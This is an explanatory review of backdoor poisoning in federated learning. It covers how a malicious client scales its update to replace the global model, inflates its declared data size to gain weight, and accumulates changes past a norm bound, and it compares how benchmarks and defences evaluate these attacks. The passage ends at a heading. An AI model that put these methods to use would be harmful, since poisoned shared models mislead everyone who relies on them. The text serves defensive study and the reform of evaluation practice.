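# How aggregation settings change the results of backdoor attacks and defences in federated learning

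## Federated averaging, backdoors and the settings of an experiment

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with many separate owners, called clients, such as phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the result to a central server, which combines the results into an improved model and sends it back to the clients. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the approach in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* and described federated averaging (FedAvg), the version on which most later work builds.

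Because the server never sees the data, it cannot check how a client trained. A few malicious clients can exploit this to plant a backdoor, which makes the model give an answer the attacker chose whenever a particular feature appears in the input and behave normally otherwise. Whether the backdoor takes hold, and whether a defence seems to stop it, depends on many numerical settings. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared published experiments before building a common benchmark, and found that they differ in the number of attackers, the way the server selects clients, the division of the data, the learning rates and even what they mean by federated averaging.

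### One round of federated averaging

Training proceeds in rounds. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, divide a round into five steps:

1. The server selects K of the N clients in the system.
2. It sends them the current global model, θᵗ.
3. Each selected client i trains that model on its own data, usually for a few passes (epochs), and arrives at a local model θᵢᵗ.
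4. The client returns its update, Δᵢᵗ = θᵢᵗ − θᵗ, and the server combines the K updates by some aggregation rule.
5. The server multiplies the combined update by the server learning rate η and adds it to the global model.

When the aggregation rule is an average, the whole round comes down to one line:

$$\theta^{t+1} = \theta^t + \eta \sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i\,\Delta_i^t$$

The original, weighted form sets wᵢ to the client's share of the round's training examples, nᵢ / Σnⱼ. The unweighted form gives every client the same weight, wᵢ = 1/K.

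Suppose a model has a single parameter, currently 1.00, and three clients. A holds 600 examples, B 300 and C 100. After local training their parameters are 1.20, 0.90 and 2.00, so the updates are +0.20, −0.10 and +1.00. The weighted average of the updates is 0.6 × 0.20 − 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 1.00 = 0.19. The unweighted average is 1.10 / 3, or about 0.37. With η = 1 the new parameter is 1.19 in the first case and 1.37 in the second. With η = 0.5 the model moves half as far.

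Now suppose that C is malicious and declares 9,100 examples instead of 100. Its weight rises from 0.10 to 0.91, the weighted average becomes 0.92, and C almost entirely determines the new model. A false size has no effect on the unweighted form, which is why Dao and colleagues use it. However, the unweighted form gives C a weight of one third, when its honest weight was a tenth. Declaring a false size also has an advantage for the attacker over enlarging the update. It does not change the update's length, so a server that shortens overlong updates would leave C's alone.

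Shi, Wan and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, call this a weight attack. Clients with very little data can claim a normal amount, or clients with a normal amount can claim far more. They tested only the first version, reasoning that an outsized claim would draw attention. In their experiment on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small images in ten classes, honest clients held 2,500 images each and attackers held 100, but all 20 clients received equal weight. With eight attackers, the model's accuracy fell by 20%, even though the server used defences that discard outlying updates. Two standard attacks reduced accuracy by only 2% to 5%. But an unweighted server would have given those clients equal weight without any lie, so the result is at least as much evidence against unweighted averaging as against trusting declared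 sizes.

*Local Data Quantity-Aware Weighted Averaging for Federated Learning with Dishonest Clients* (2025) offers a possible solution, in which the server estimates each client's data volume from what the client uploads. When clients declared false data volumes, the method improved the global model's performance by an average of 3.17% over four common aggregation methods. However, an attacker who controls its own update may also be able to manipulate the estimate.

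Papers that use the name FedAvg or the symbol η can therefore mean different formulas. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) divide the sum of the updates by N, whereas the formula above divides by K. Their η of 1 for image classification, with N = 100 and K = 10, is a server learning rate of 0.1 in the notation above. Their η of 800 for word prediction, with 83,293 clients and 100 per round, is about 0.96. The sign before η also varies. Dao and colleagues define the update as the local model minus the global model, which calls for a plus, but they print a minus.

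### Backdoors and other poisoning

A backdoor has a trigger, the feature that sets it off, and a target class, the label the attacker wants the model to give. Bagdasaryan and colleagues made an image classifier label cars with racing stripes as birds. In this attack, which they call a semantic backdoor, the trigger is part of the scene, so nobody has to alter the image when the model is in use. A pixel-pattern backdoor requires the attacker to add a small pattern to each image. In word prediction, the trigger can be the opening of a sentence and the target a brand name that completes it.

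Untargeted poisoning, such as the weight attack that Shi and colleagues tested, aims to lower accuracy on all inputs. The server's operator can notice this damage in the ordinary accuracy figures, which a backdoor attacker wants to avoid. In *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning*, Lachnit and Karame (2025) write the backdoor attacker's goal as a constrained problem, in which the attacker tries to make the backdoor work as often as possible while keeping the loss of ordinary accuracy within a tolerance.

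Evidence about untargeted attacks does not necessarily apply to backdoors, or vice versa. In *Decoding FL Defenses*, Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed the experimental set-ups of 50 defence papers and re-examined three defences. They focused on untargeted attacks because they consider these stronger. Their criticisms of experimental practice apply widely, but their accuracy figures do not show how well the three defences work against backdoors.

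In data poisoning, the malicious client adds examples that carry the trigger and the target label, trains on them, and submits the resulting update. In model poisoning, it also interferes with the training procedure or alters the update itself. The simplest way to alter the update is to multiply it by a scaling factor γ so that averaging doesn't cancel it out. Bagdasaryan and colleagues compared the two attacks on CIFAR-10. When one malicious client took part in one round, data poisoning alone failed to plant the backdoor, while a scaled update immediately raised the backdoor's success rate to almost 100%. In repeated attacks, an attacker who scaled its updates and controlled 1% of the clients did as well as a data poisoner who controlled 20%. The scaling attacker also trained for six epochs while benign clients trained for two, and started at half their learning rate, so the comparison measures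 the combined effect of scaling and these other changes.

### Three measurements

Let fₜ be the global model after round t, X* a set of test inputs that carry the trigger, y* the target class, and t₀ the last round of the attack. The attack success rate (ASR) and the clean accuracy are

$$\mathrm{ASR}(t) = \frac{|\{x \in X^* : f_t(x) = y^*\}|}{|X^*|}, \qquad \mathrm{Clean}(t) = \frac{|\{(x,y) \in D_{\text{test}} : f_t(x) = y\}|}{|D_{\text{test}}|}$$

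where D_test holds ordinary test examples with their correct labels. Lachnit and Karame call these backdoor accuracy and main task accuracy. Lifespan measures how long the backdoor outlives the attack, given a threshold τ that most papers set at 50%:

$$L_\tau = \max\{t : \mathrm{ASR}(t) > \tau\} - t_0$$

In a hypothetical training run, malicious clients send poisoned updates in rounds 101 to 105. These rounds are called the attack window.

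| Round | Phase | ASR (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | before | 6 | 85.0 |
| 101 | attack | 21 | 84.6 |
| 102 | attack | 48 | 84.2 |
| 103 | attack | 70 | 84.1 |
| 104 | attack | 84 | 83.9 |
| 105 | attack | 90 | 84.0 |
| 106 | after | 82 | 84.3 |
| 107 | after | 71 | 84.5 |
| 108 | after | 58 | 84.6 |
| 109 | after | 47 | 84.8 |
| 110 | after | 53 | 84.9 |
| 111 | after | 44 | 85.0 |

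At the end of the attack, the ASR is 90% and the clean accuracy is 84.0%, one percentage point below its starting value. The average ASR over the attack window is only 62.6%, because the backdoor took a few rounds to form. Dao and colleagues exclude the early rounds by averaging over the last 30 rounds of a 300-round window, and they report the highest value separately. Averages taken after the attack depend on when the experimenter stops measuring. The average over the six rounds shown is 59%, but six more rounds at 10% would lower it to 35%.

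The lifespan is five rounds by the formula, since round 110 is the last above 50%, but three if the count stops at the first dip. This ambiguity dates back to *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the measure along with an attack designed to last. *Neurotoxin* defines lifespan in words by the first round below the threshold, but in symbols by the last round above it. The two definitions agree only if the ASR falls without recovering. Papers also differ slightly in where they start counting. *Chameleon* (2023), which presents another attack built for durability, starts from the round in which the poisoning ends, while *Neurotoxin* starts from the first round without the attacker.

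The measured lifespan also cannot exceed the length of the run. Dao and colleagues continue for 300 rounds after the attack, and several of their lifespans are listed as 299, which means only that the backdoor still worked when the run ended. Lachnit and Karame train for another 4,000 rounds.

ASR needs a baseline too, because a clean model scores above zero if some triggered inputs already belong to the target class. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' pixel-pattern test, the baseline was 10% because a tenth of the images were of birds, the target class. Some attacks optimise their trigger against the model itself, and Dao and colleagues measured an ASR of up to 60% for one of these before any poisoning began. The choice of test inputs also matters. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested each semantic image backdoor on 1,000 images, but these were rotated and cropped versions of three originals.

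No single metric can replace the others. When Dao and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 with a fixed pixel pattern, the ASR over the last 30 attack rounds was similar whether the server used plain averaging (58.2%) or took the median of each coordinate (59.5%). But the backdoor's lifespan was 263 rounds under averaging and 6 under the median.

### Who controls which setting

| Who decides | Settings |
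|---|---|
| Attacker | scaling factor γ; poison ratio (the share of poisoned examples in its training data); its own learning rate, epochs and batch size |
| Server | clients per round K; server learning rate η; the aggregation rule and its parameters, such as the norm bound C (the greatest length an update may have), the trim count b (how many extreme values the server discards at each end) and the assumed number of malicious clients f |
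| Benign clients | learning rate, epochs, batch size |
| Experimenter | number of clients N and the malicious share; attack window; data split; random seed |

The row for benign clients needs a qualification, because in practice the server chooses their training settings in advance and broadcasts them. Honest clients use these settings, but malicious clients don't have to. Lachnit and Karame point out that the attacker can read the benign settings before choosing its own. The attacker does not control the aggregation rule, and Lachnit and Karame assume that it does not know the rule either. Other threat models give the attacker more knowledge or control.

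When a result depends on a setting, its interpretation depends on who controls that setting. A defence that works at one scaling factor but fails at another should be judged by the failure, because the attacker will pick the factor that defeats it. If the defence works only at some server learning rates, the operator can choose one of those, provided clean accuracy survives. The experimenter's settings represent facts that nobody in a deployed system chooses freely, such as which clients have similar data, so a result that holds for only one value of such a setting provides little evidence about deployment.

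### Dividing the data among clients

The data split determines which examples each client holds. Real clients hold different data. For example, one phone's photographs may be mostly of dogs and another's mostly of food. Researchers call such data non-IID, meaning that the clients' examples are not independent draws from one common distribution. Some datasets have a natural division, such as by the author of each post, but for the rest the experimenter has to invent one. McMahan and colleagues sorted handwritten digits by label, cut them into 200 shards and gave each of 100 clients two shards, so most clients had examples of only two digits.

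The most common method today draws the proportions at random from a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over sets of shares that add up to one. The survey *Non-IID data in Federated Learning* (2024) found it in 27% of papers. *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification* (Hsu, Qi and Brown, 2019) uses it to draw a set of class shares for each client. A parameter α controls how uneven the shares are. The clients' mixes become the same as α grows, and each client holds a single class as α approaches zero. Learning rates across about two orders of magnitude gave good accuracy at high α, but the rate needed careful tuning at low α and with few clients per round. Changing the split without adjusting the learning rate therefore changes both the data and how well the rate suits them.

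Backdoor papers use values of α such as 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, but the same value can describe different splits. Hsu and colleagues give each of 100 clients exactly 500 images. *FedAgain* (2026), a study of kidney-stone identification, instead divides each class among the clients, so the clients' dataset sizes also vary. For CIFAR-10 with 100 clients and α = 0.5, that procedure gives sizes with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of about 220. Weighted and unweighted averaging, which coincide when sizes are equal, then give different results. The class mix also differs, because Hsu and colleagues spread α over the ten classes, while the class-by-class draw applies the full α to every client. At α = 0.5, the standard deviation of a class's share of a client's data is about 0.24 with Hsu and colleagues' method and 0.12 with the class-by-class draw.

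### What sensitivity means

A result is sensitive to a setting if it changes a good deal when that setting changes and the others stay fixed. The simplest measure of sensitivity is the gap between the highest and lowest ASR over the range tested. A second question is whether the ranking of two methods changes, since the ASR can rise by 30 points under both defences without changing which one is better.

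*Your Privacy My Cloak* (2026) tests an attack on federated learning with differential privacy, which adds noise to hide individual contributions. Varying the aggregation weights had little effect on the attack success rate (ASR). The experiment multiplied the clients' weights by random factors with a standard deviation of up to half their mean. The ASR stayed between 93.58% and 93.85% on CIFAR-10 and at 100% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, though the MNIST test could not have shown an increase. The factors applied to benign and malicious clients alike, so the experiment did not test a client that inflates only its own weight.

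The ranking of two defences can reverse when the attack changes. Dao and colleagues tested Krum, which keeps only the update closest to its neighbours, and the trimmed mean, which drops the extreme values in each coordinate. Against a fixed pixel pattern on CIFAR-10, spread over a 300-round window, the ASR was 5.1% with Krum and 82.6% with the trimmed mean. Against a single-round attack with scaled updates, it was 75.8% with Krum and 0.8% with the trimmed mean.

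Chance can also produce an apparent reversal, because the random seed fixes the initial model, the selection of clients and often the data split. In *When Does Trust Help?* (2026), an evaluation of defences for detecting network intrusions, a pilot with three seeds suggested a large, significant gap between methods on one dataset. With six seeds, the remaining difference in ASR was no longer significant (p = 0.20). In the study's stress tests, the variation between seeds ranged from 0.10 to 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a difference of ten points between two single runs could come from the seed alone.

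## The attacker's scaling factor and the server learning rate

The server learning rate η and the attacker's scaling factor γ both multiply the malicious update, so a reported γ is hard to interpret unless the paper also gives η and the formula that uses it.

### How one update replaces the model

Bagdasaryan and colleagues choose γ so that it exactly undoes the server's averaging, a method they call model replacement. Let a be the factor by which the server multiplies each update, X the backdoored model that the attacker has trained, and B the sum of the benign clients' updates. If the attacker submits an update Δₘ, the new global model is

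$$\theta^{t+1} = \theta^t + a\,(\Delta_m + B)$$

The attacker wants the left side to equal X. Solving for its own update gives

$$\Delta_m = \frac{1}{a}(X - \theta^t) - B$$

The attacker cannot see B, so it drops that term and sends γ(X − θᵗ) with γ = 1/a. The server's new model is then X + aB, the attacker's model plus the benign clients' contribution.

The method therefore needs aB to be small compared with the distance from θᵗ to X. Bagdasaryan and colleagues argue that this holds near convergence, when the benign updates mostly reflect peculiarities of each client's data and largely cancel when added. *Attack of the Tails* (2020), which uses the same scaling in one of its attacks, justifies it by assuming that every honest client returns almost exactly the model it received. This assumption is stronger than necessary, because it is enough for the benign updates to cancel.

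Suppose a model has one parameter, currently 1.00, and an attacker wants to change it to 1.50. The server multiplies each update by a = 0.01, and nine benign updates add up to 0.20. Without scaling, the attacker submits an update of 0.50 and the new value is 1 + 0.01 × (0.50 + 0.20) = 1.007, so the attack has almost no effect. If the attacker multiplies its update by γ = 100, the new value is 1 + 0.01 × (50 + 0.20) = 1.502.

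Now suppose that training has just begun and all nine benign clients send +0.50, so their updates don't cancel. With a = 0.01 and γ = 100, the result is 1.545, still close to the target. With a = 0.1 and γ = 10, it is 1.95, and the error is almost as large as the change the attacker intended. The assumption that benign updates cancel matters much more at a high server learning rate than at a low one.

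A second weakness of an early attack is that later rounds erase it. In a 10,000-round word-prediction run, Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that backdoors planted in the very early rounds soon disappeared, while those planted after round 1,000 tended to last. Early in training, the clients are all learning the same common patterns, so their combined update is large and overwrites the weights that hold the backdoor.

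### Two meanings of the same η

The factor a depends on how the server's formula is written. Bagdasaryan and colleagues divide by N instead of K, so a = η/N and the required scaling factor is γ = N/η. *DBA* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2020) studies backdoors whose trigger is split among several attackers. It multiplies the mean of the K selected clients' updates by η, so a = η/K and γ = K/η. Dao and colleagues also use this formula.

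The table shows what a reported "γ = 100" does in four set-ups, each with 100 clients and 10 selected per round.

| Server multiplies | η | Factor on each update | γ for full replacement | Effect of γ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the sum by η/N | 1 | 0.01 | 100 | replaces the model |
| the mean by η | 0.1 | 0.01 | 100 | replaces the model |
| the mean by η | 1 | 0.1 | 10 | overshoots tenfold |
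| the sum by η/N | 0.1 | 0.001 | 1,000 | moves a tenth of the way |

The first two rows are the published image-classification settings of Bagdasaryan and colleagues and of Xie and colleagues. The two settings are equivalent, although their reported values of η differ by a factor of ten. For word prediction, Bagdasaryan and colleagues also report γ = 100. Full replacement would require 83,293 / 800, or about 104, so their update moves the global model 96% of the way to the attacker's model.

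The conventions also differ when an experiment varies K, the number of selected clients. The formula with η/N does not include K, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues accordingly state that their attack's performance does not depend on it. With η/K, raising K from 10 to 50 at a fixed η cuts the weight of each update to a fifth. If γ stays the same, the attacker then looks much weaker, and the experimenter may wrongly conclude that selecting more clients is generally protective.

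A third formula applies when the server weights clients by dataset size. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) sets γ to the total number of examples held by the selected clients, divided by η times the number held by the attacker. At η = 1, an attacker with 10% of the round's data needs γ = 10, and one with 60% needs γ = 1.67. Client C from the earlier example, which falsely claims to hold 91% of the data, needs γ = 1.1.

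Two papers also misprint the formulas. Xie and colleagues define the scaling factor as η/N, the inverse of the formula they cite. With η = 0.1 and 100 clients, that would shrink the malicious update to a thousandth of its length, whereas their experiments use γ = 100. *Beyond Traditional Threats* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the right scaling factor but inverts the server's formula, so that the server multiplies the summed updates by N/η. Anyone who reimplements either paper from its equations alone will get a different attack, so they should check the factor in the code.

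### Too little scaling, too much, and several attackers at once

Whatever the convention, the product aγ shows how far the attack carries the model towards X:

$$\theta^{t+1} = \theta^t + a\gamma\,(X - \theta^t) + aB$$

At aγ = 1 the model lands on X. In the one-parameter example, γ = 20 gives aγ = 0.2 and a new value of 1.102, a fifth of the way to X. At γ = 1,000, aγ is 10 and the parameter becomes 6.002. The attacker has trained X to do well on both ordinary and triggered inputs, but has no assurance that a model ten times as far from the starting model will do so. Undershooting should therefore lower the ASR, and a large overshoot should put clean accuracy at risk, and eventually the ASR as well.

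The published sweeps only partly support this. Bagdasaryan and colleagues varied γ for word prediction in a set-up where full replacement required γ = 100. At that value, backdoor accuracy in the next global model reached 100%. It remained high at smaller values, which suggests that a model can acquire a backdoor well before it reaches X. A smaller γ also made the submitted model more accurate on ordinary text. Surprisingly, values above 100 did not severely reduce the global model's accuracy.

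That last result may be partly due to the task. Word embeddings, the numbers that represent individual words, make up 94% of this model's weights, and each client changes only the embeddings of words in its own data. The attacker also trains its model to behave like the global one on almost everything except a single trigger sentence. Overshooting such a narrow change could leave most predictions unchanged. An image classifier uses the same filters for every picture, so the finding may not apply to one.

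*Curse or Redemption?* (2021), a study of how differences between clients' data affect robustness, tried scaling factors of 5 and 10. The ASR was only slightly higher than without scaling, and accuracy fell. However, the paper describes the operation as scaling up the models' weights, which could mean multiplying the whole model instead of its difference from the global model. Multiplying the whole model by 5 would distort the result even if the attacker had learned nothing. Papers use "weight scaling" loosely for both operations, so it is hard to know how much this experiment counts against model replacement.

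Xie and colleagues also varied γ, among other factors in their attack. In their main single-round comparison, they fixed it at 100 with η = 0.1, and both the split trigger and an ordinary one reached a high ASR on all four datasets. The two backdoors then faded at very different speeds, so full replacement determines how strong a backdoor is at first but not how long it lasts. Fifty rounds later, the ASR on handwritten digits was 89% for the split trigger and 21% for the ordinary one.

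Later papers have used different values. *Backdoor Federated Learning by Poisoning Backdoor-Critical Layers* (2023) uses a factor of 5 for its scaling attack baseline. With ten clients per round and η = 1, that would move the model halfway to X. With η = 0.1, the model would move only a twentieth of the way, and the baseline would be very weak.

An attacker who knows neither N nor η can still find a workable γ. Bagdasaryan and colleagues suggest raising γ slightly each round and testing the backdoor on the next global model. This requires the server to select the attacker's client repeatedly, so an attacker whose client is selected only once has to guess γ.

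Scaling is harder to judge when a round includes several malicious clients. If two each send a fully scaled update towards the same X, the model moves twice the intended distance. Bagdasaryan and colleagues avoid this by having the attackers divide one update between them. Xie and colleagues instead spread their attackers over different rounds. On handwritten digits, the four parts of the trigger arrive in rounds 12, 14, 16 and 18.

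If attackers cannot control when they are selected, two or more will be selected together fairly often. This happens in about 26% of rounds when 10 of 100 clients are malicious and the server selects 10 at random. If an evaluation gives each attacker the full γ without coordination, the attack replaces the global model in rounds with one attacker and overshoots in rounds with more. The average ASR mixes these two cases and is not a reliable measure of either.

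### When scaling destroys the model

The clearest published case of overscaling comes from Lachnit and Karame's study of the clients' training settings. One of the four attacks they used was the full combination backdoor attack (FCBA), which Liu and colleagues introduced. FCBA cuts the trigger into four pieces and gives each of 14 malicious clients a different combination of one, two or three pieces. In the original version, each client sends a single scaled update, with γ starting at N/η.

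Lachnit and Karame trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, 10 of them malicious, and ran the attack for 200 rounds. When the malicious clients used batches of 32 images and the benign clients used 64 or 128, training collapsed. The attack success rate fell to nearly zero and clean accuracy fell to 10%, the same as random guessing among ten classes. Reducing the benign batch size from 128 to 32 raised clean accuracy under this attack by up to 71 percentage points.

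They attribute this to the scaling. A client with 500 images takes about 8 training steps per epoch with batches of 64 and about 16 with batches of 32. With the smaller batches, the malicious model drifts further from the global one and overfits to its own data, and scaling multiplies that drift. Large benign batches add to the problem because the benign clients take fewer steps and pull the model back less.

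Their other three attacks support this explanation, since clean accuracy under those attacks changed by less than one percentage point across the same batch sizes. The explanation is still an inference, but a rerun with the same small batches and a lower γ would test it directly. A high malicious learning rate can also disrupt training, as it did with DarkFed, another of the attacks, which diverged when the rate was too high. Lachnit and Karame attribute that divergence to exploding gradients. They had also adapted FCBA to their own threat model, in which the same clients can attack repeatedly during the window. Repeated scaled updates leave benign clients less time to repair the damage than the single submissions in the original FCBA.

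The collapse shows that aγ = 1 does not by itself make an attack safe for the attacker. The product fixes the distance only as a multiple of X − θᵗ, whose length depends on the attacker's batch size, epochs and learning rate. Changing any of these while holding γ fixed therefore changes how much damage scaling can do.

This collapse can also mislead anyone evaluating a defence, because an ASR near zero looks like a success when the attacker has broken the model it wanted to exploit. Lachnit and Karame discuss a similar collapse at high malicious learning rates and point out that no rational adversary would choose such settings. Averaging ASR over all settings would count these failures in the defence's favour. Using the highest ASR that the attacker can reach at an acceptable clean accuracy avoids this mistake.

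### BackFed and its server learning rate experiment

BackFed, the benchmark that Dao and colleagues built, contains 14 attacks and 17 defences. Its main tasks differ considerably in scale:

| Dataset | Task | Model | Clients | Selected per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | classifying images | ResNet-18 | 100 | 10 |
| MNIST | recognising digits | LeNet | 100 | 10 |
| FEMNIST | recognising handwriting | LeNet | 3,550 | 30 |
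| Sentiment140 | judging the mood of tweets | ALBERT | 660,120 | 50 |
| Reddit | predicting the next word | LSTM | 83,293 | 100 |

For CIFAR-10, they divide the data with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5 and first train without attackers for 2,000 rounds, which brings clean accuracy to 74.01%. The attacker then controls 10% of the clients, each holding different data. In the standard attack, the server selects clients at random, and each malicious client it selects poisons 20 of the 64 examples in every batch without scaling its update. The attack and the follow-up period each last 300 rounds.

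When testing a defence, Dao and colleagues start from the model trained with plain averaging and run the defence without attackers for 300 rounds, so that training can adjust to the new aggregation rule. They set η to 0.1 for every defence that uses a server learning rate. A separate single-round attack uses model replacement.

The server learning rate experiment tested a fixed pixel pattern against plain averaging at several values of η. At higher values, the backdoor formed faster and reached a higher ASR during the attack, but it also faded faster afterwards. At η = 0.1, the backdoor took longer to form and lasted longer. Dao and colleagues recommend a rate between 0.4 and 0.6 as a compromise.

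Simple arithmetic accounts for most of this pattern. Suppose that one round of local training, if the server adopted it in full, would close 5% of the remaining gap between the current model and a fully backdoored one. At η = 1, 30 rounds close 79% of the initial gap. At η = 0.1, each round closes only 0.5% of the remaining gap, so 30 rounds close 14%, and reaching 78% takes 300 rounds. Recovery slows in the same proportion. In this simplified picture, η mainly sets how fast the model changes, including through ordinary learning.

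If that is right, no single range of η suits every attack, because the best value depends on how long the attack lasts. A low η protects well against an attacker who is present for 30 rounds but much less against one who stays for 300, and it slows recovery in both cases.

The evidence for 0.4 to 0.6 is also thin. It comes from one attack against one aggregation rule, and the accompanying discussion omits the dataset, the number of seeds and the clean accuracy at the recommended values. Clean accuracy matters here because Bagdasaryan and colleagues note that tasks like CIFAR-10 need a low η to converge. Their own setting was equivalent to 0.1, a quarter or less of what Dao and colleagues advise. The effect's direction and mechanism are plausible, but the recommended range is best treated as a starting point for tuning.

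An operator who follows the advice first needs to check how the code defines the server learning rate η. The recommended range applies when the server multiplies the mean of the K clients' updates by η. If the code instead multiplies their sum by η/N, with 100 clients and 10 per round, the equivalent range is 4 to 6. Entering 0.5 there would give an effective rate of 0.05, which is lower than the 0.1 that Dao and colleagues found to prolong backdoors.

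Their own comparison of defences used η = 0.1, outside the range they recommend, so backdoors may last longer in their results than they would at 0.5. Lachnit and Karame use a formula with no server learning rate, which is equivalent to η = 1. This could account for part of any difference in backdoor lifespan between the two studies. Xie and colleagues have a similar problem within one paper. They ran all their single-round attacks at η = 0.1 but most of their multi-round attacks at η = 1, and they used the single-round attacks to study how fast backdoors fade.

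The experiment also leaves out an attacker who scales its update. Such an attacker can set γ = K/η, which cancels η out of aγ. If the server halves its learning rate, the attacker can double γ to compensate. Without a limit on the length of updates, the server learning rate therefore offers no protection against the initial replacement. It affects only what happens afterwards, when a higher rate helps because benign updates overwrite the backdoor sooner. With a norm bound C, one client can move the model by at most ηC/K, so lowering η reduces how far an attacker can move it.

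### Is scaling realistic?

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, argue that practical attackers should never scale their updates. They say earlier papers could use scaling because they assumed secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the combined update and so hides any unusual individual one. More than half of the industrial platforms they surveyed do not offer secure aggregation. Scaling also significantly harmed clean accuracy in their experiments, which would expose the attacker. They therefore exclude scaling from the threat model for TFLlib, the framework they built to test attacks under practical conditions.

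Numbers to support the second claim are hard to find. Chen and colleagues do not compare the same attack at different values of γ or specify the scaling coefficients, and they show clean accuracy only as curves. Their most striking example is the split-trigger attack on a dataset of shopping records, where clean accuracy collapsed at one proportion of malicious clients. Scaling did not cause that collapse if the threat model excludes it, and if the attack did use scaling, readers need to know by how much. The server's formula in TFLlib has no η, so the right factor for ten clients of equal size is 10, and a γ of 100 copied from an older paper would be ten times too large.

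Their results for model replacement are ambiguous in the same way. The attack remains in the benchmark even though it consists of scaling, and they found it largely ineffective on the shopping records. It may be weak under realistic conditions, or they may have run it without the scaling that makes it work.

Other results support their position better. The collapse that Lachnit and Karame observed would be impossible to miss. Even when training did not collapse, changing the benign clients' epochs or weight decay (a penalty on large weights) moved clean accuracy by up to about 6 percentage points under FCBA, compared with less than 3 under the unscaled attacks. *Curse or Redemption?* also found a loss of accuracy, though the reservation about its method still applies.

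Other experiments show that the damage is avoidable. Bagdasaryan and colleagues saw no effect on main-task accuracy from a single scaled update. When they planted ten word-prediction backdoors at once, accuracy fell by less than 1%. Dao and colleagues ran model replacement for 200 rounds on their two language tasks. The ASR stayed above 95% during the attack and for 200 rounds afterwards. Clean accuracy on the tweets dropped by more than 3% when the attack began and then gradually recovered. An operator watching closely might notice this drop, but accuracy did not collapse, and a more careful attacker could choose a smaller γ.

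The argument from secure aggregation is also weaker than it looks. Five of the nine industrial platforms that Chen and colleagues list lack secure aggregation. Three of those five offer homomorphic encryption, which lets a server add up values it cannot read, and two of those three also offer multi-party computation, which can serve a similar purpose. The other two of the five are simulators. Every listed platform meant for real deployment therefore has some technique that could hide individual updates, though operators may not switch it on.

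A more convincing reason for an attacker to avoid scaling is that a scaled update stands out when the server can see it. In Dao and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, the single-round scaled attack reached an ASR of 99.4% against plain averaging, compared with 58.2% for the unscaled 300-round attack. The unscaled attack did better against a norm bound (48.9% versus 0.0%) and against RFA, which replaces the mean with an approximate geometric median (81.0% versus 23.3%). The two attacks also differ in length, so scaling may not explain the whole gap. In 2020, Xie and colleagues tested robust aggregation only against their unscaled attack because scaling made their other attack easier to detect.

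But this objection applies only where the server runs such a defence. Chen and colleagues list robust aggregation rules for only two of the nine industrial platforms, and plain averaging is the most common default. A moderately scaled update is still an effective attack against plain averaging, so an evaluation that left it out would underestimate the risk to the simplest systems. Testing only this attack, however, would make the defences that catch it most easily look more effective than they are.

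## Choosing the norm bound and the noise

A server can limit the effect of malicious updates without working out which ones are malicious. In norm clipping, it measures the length of every update (the square root of the sum of the squared parameter changes) and shrinks any update that is longer than the norm bound C:

$$\tilde{\Delta}_i = \Delta_i \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert \Delta_i \rVert}\right)$$

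The shortened update keeps its direction. If m of the K selected clients are malicious and the server takes an unweighted mean, those clients together can move the global model in one round by at most

$$\frac{\eta\, m\, C}{K}$$

whatever scaling factor they choose. With a weighted mean, m/K becomes the malicious clients' share of the declared data, which they can inflate.

"Clipping" has other meanings in this literature. Some defences clip the parameters of the global model, and many training programs clip the gradient at each local step, but neither operation imposes the limit above.

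### One round and three hundred rounds

For example, with K = 10, C = 1, η = 1 and m = 1, an attacker might train an update of length 0.5 that contains a working backdoor. Full replacement requires γ = 10, which stretches the update to length 5. The server clips it to length 1, so the effective scaling factor is 2, and averaging over ten clients moves the global model by 0.1. This is a fifth of the way to the attacker's model, and later benign updates can undo it.

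But the limit applies to each round separately. If one malicious client takes part in each of 300 rounds and always pushes in the same direction, the movements can total 30, which is 60 times the distance needed. This is why clipping stops single-round attacks much better than repeated ones.

Benign clients' updates partly undo the backdoor change as it accumulates. In a simplified model, these updates are also about 0.5 long and remove 5% of the accumulated change per round. The change passes the required 0.5 in the sixth round and levels off at 2.0, where the 5% loss equals the attacker's push of 0.1. With C = 0.5, it levels off at 1.0. Lowering C further doesn't reduce this level, because the server then shortens the benign updates too, which weakens the correction in proportion to the attack. Lowering η only makes the attack take longer.

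In this example no norm bound keeps the backdoor out. If the benign clients undid 20% per round instead, any C below 1 would keep it out. So whether a usable bound exists depends heavily on how strongly the benign clients' data contradict the backdoor.

### The early evidence on handwritten digits

*Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* tested several norm bounds on digits written by 3,383 people, from the EMNIST dataset. The server selected 30 clients per round and used η = 1, and one of the 30 was always malicious. The attacker wanted the model to read 7s written by 30 particular people as 1s. It knew the bound, C, and during training it repeatedly pulled its model back to within C/30 of the global model. It then multiplied the update by 30, so that it arrived just within the bound.

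With a norm bound of C = 3, the defence largely stopped the attack. It had almost no effect on the main task because, in most rounds, 90% of benign updates had norms below 2 and so were not clipped. Raising the bound to C = 5 let the attack succeed, although it increased the distance the attacker could move the model only from 0.1 to 0.17 per round.

The set-up favoured the defence because benign clients held correctly labelled 7s from the targeted writers, so their updates counteracted the backdoor. They would do less to counteract a pixel-pattern trigger that never appears in benign data. Sun and colleagues acknowledged that a better attack might exist within the same bound, particularly for an attacker who can plan over several rounds.

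A reimplementation that follows the defence's printed equation will add up the clipped updates without dividing by K, but C = 3 converts into a movement of 0.1 only if the server averages them.

### Clipping in recent tests

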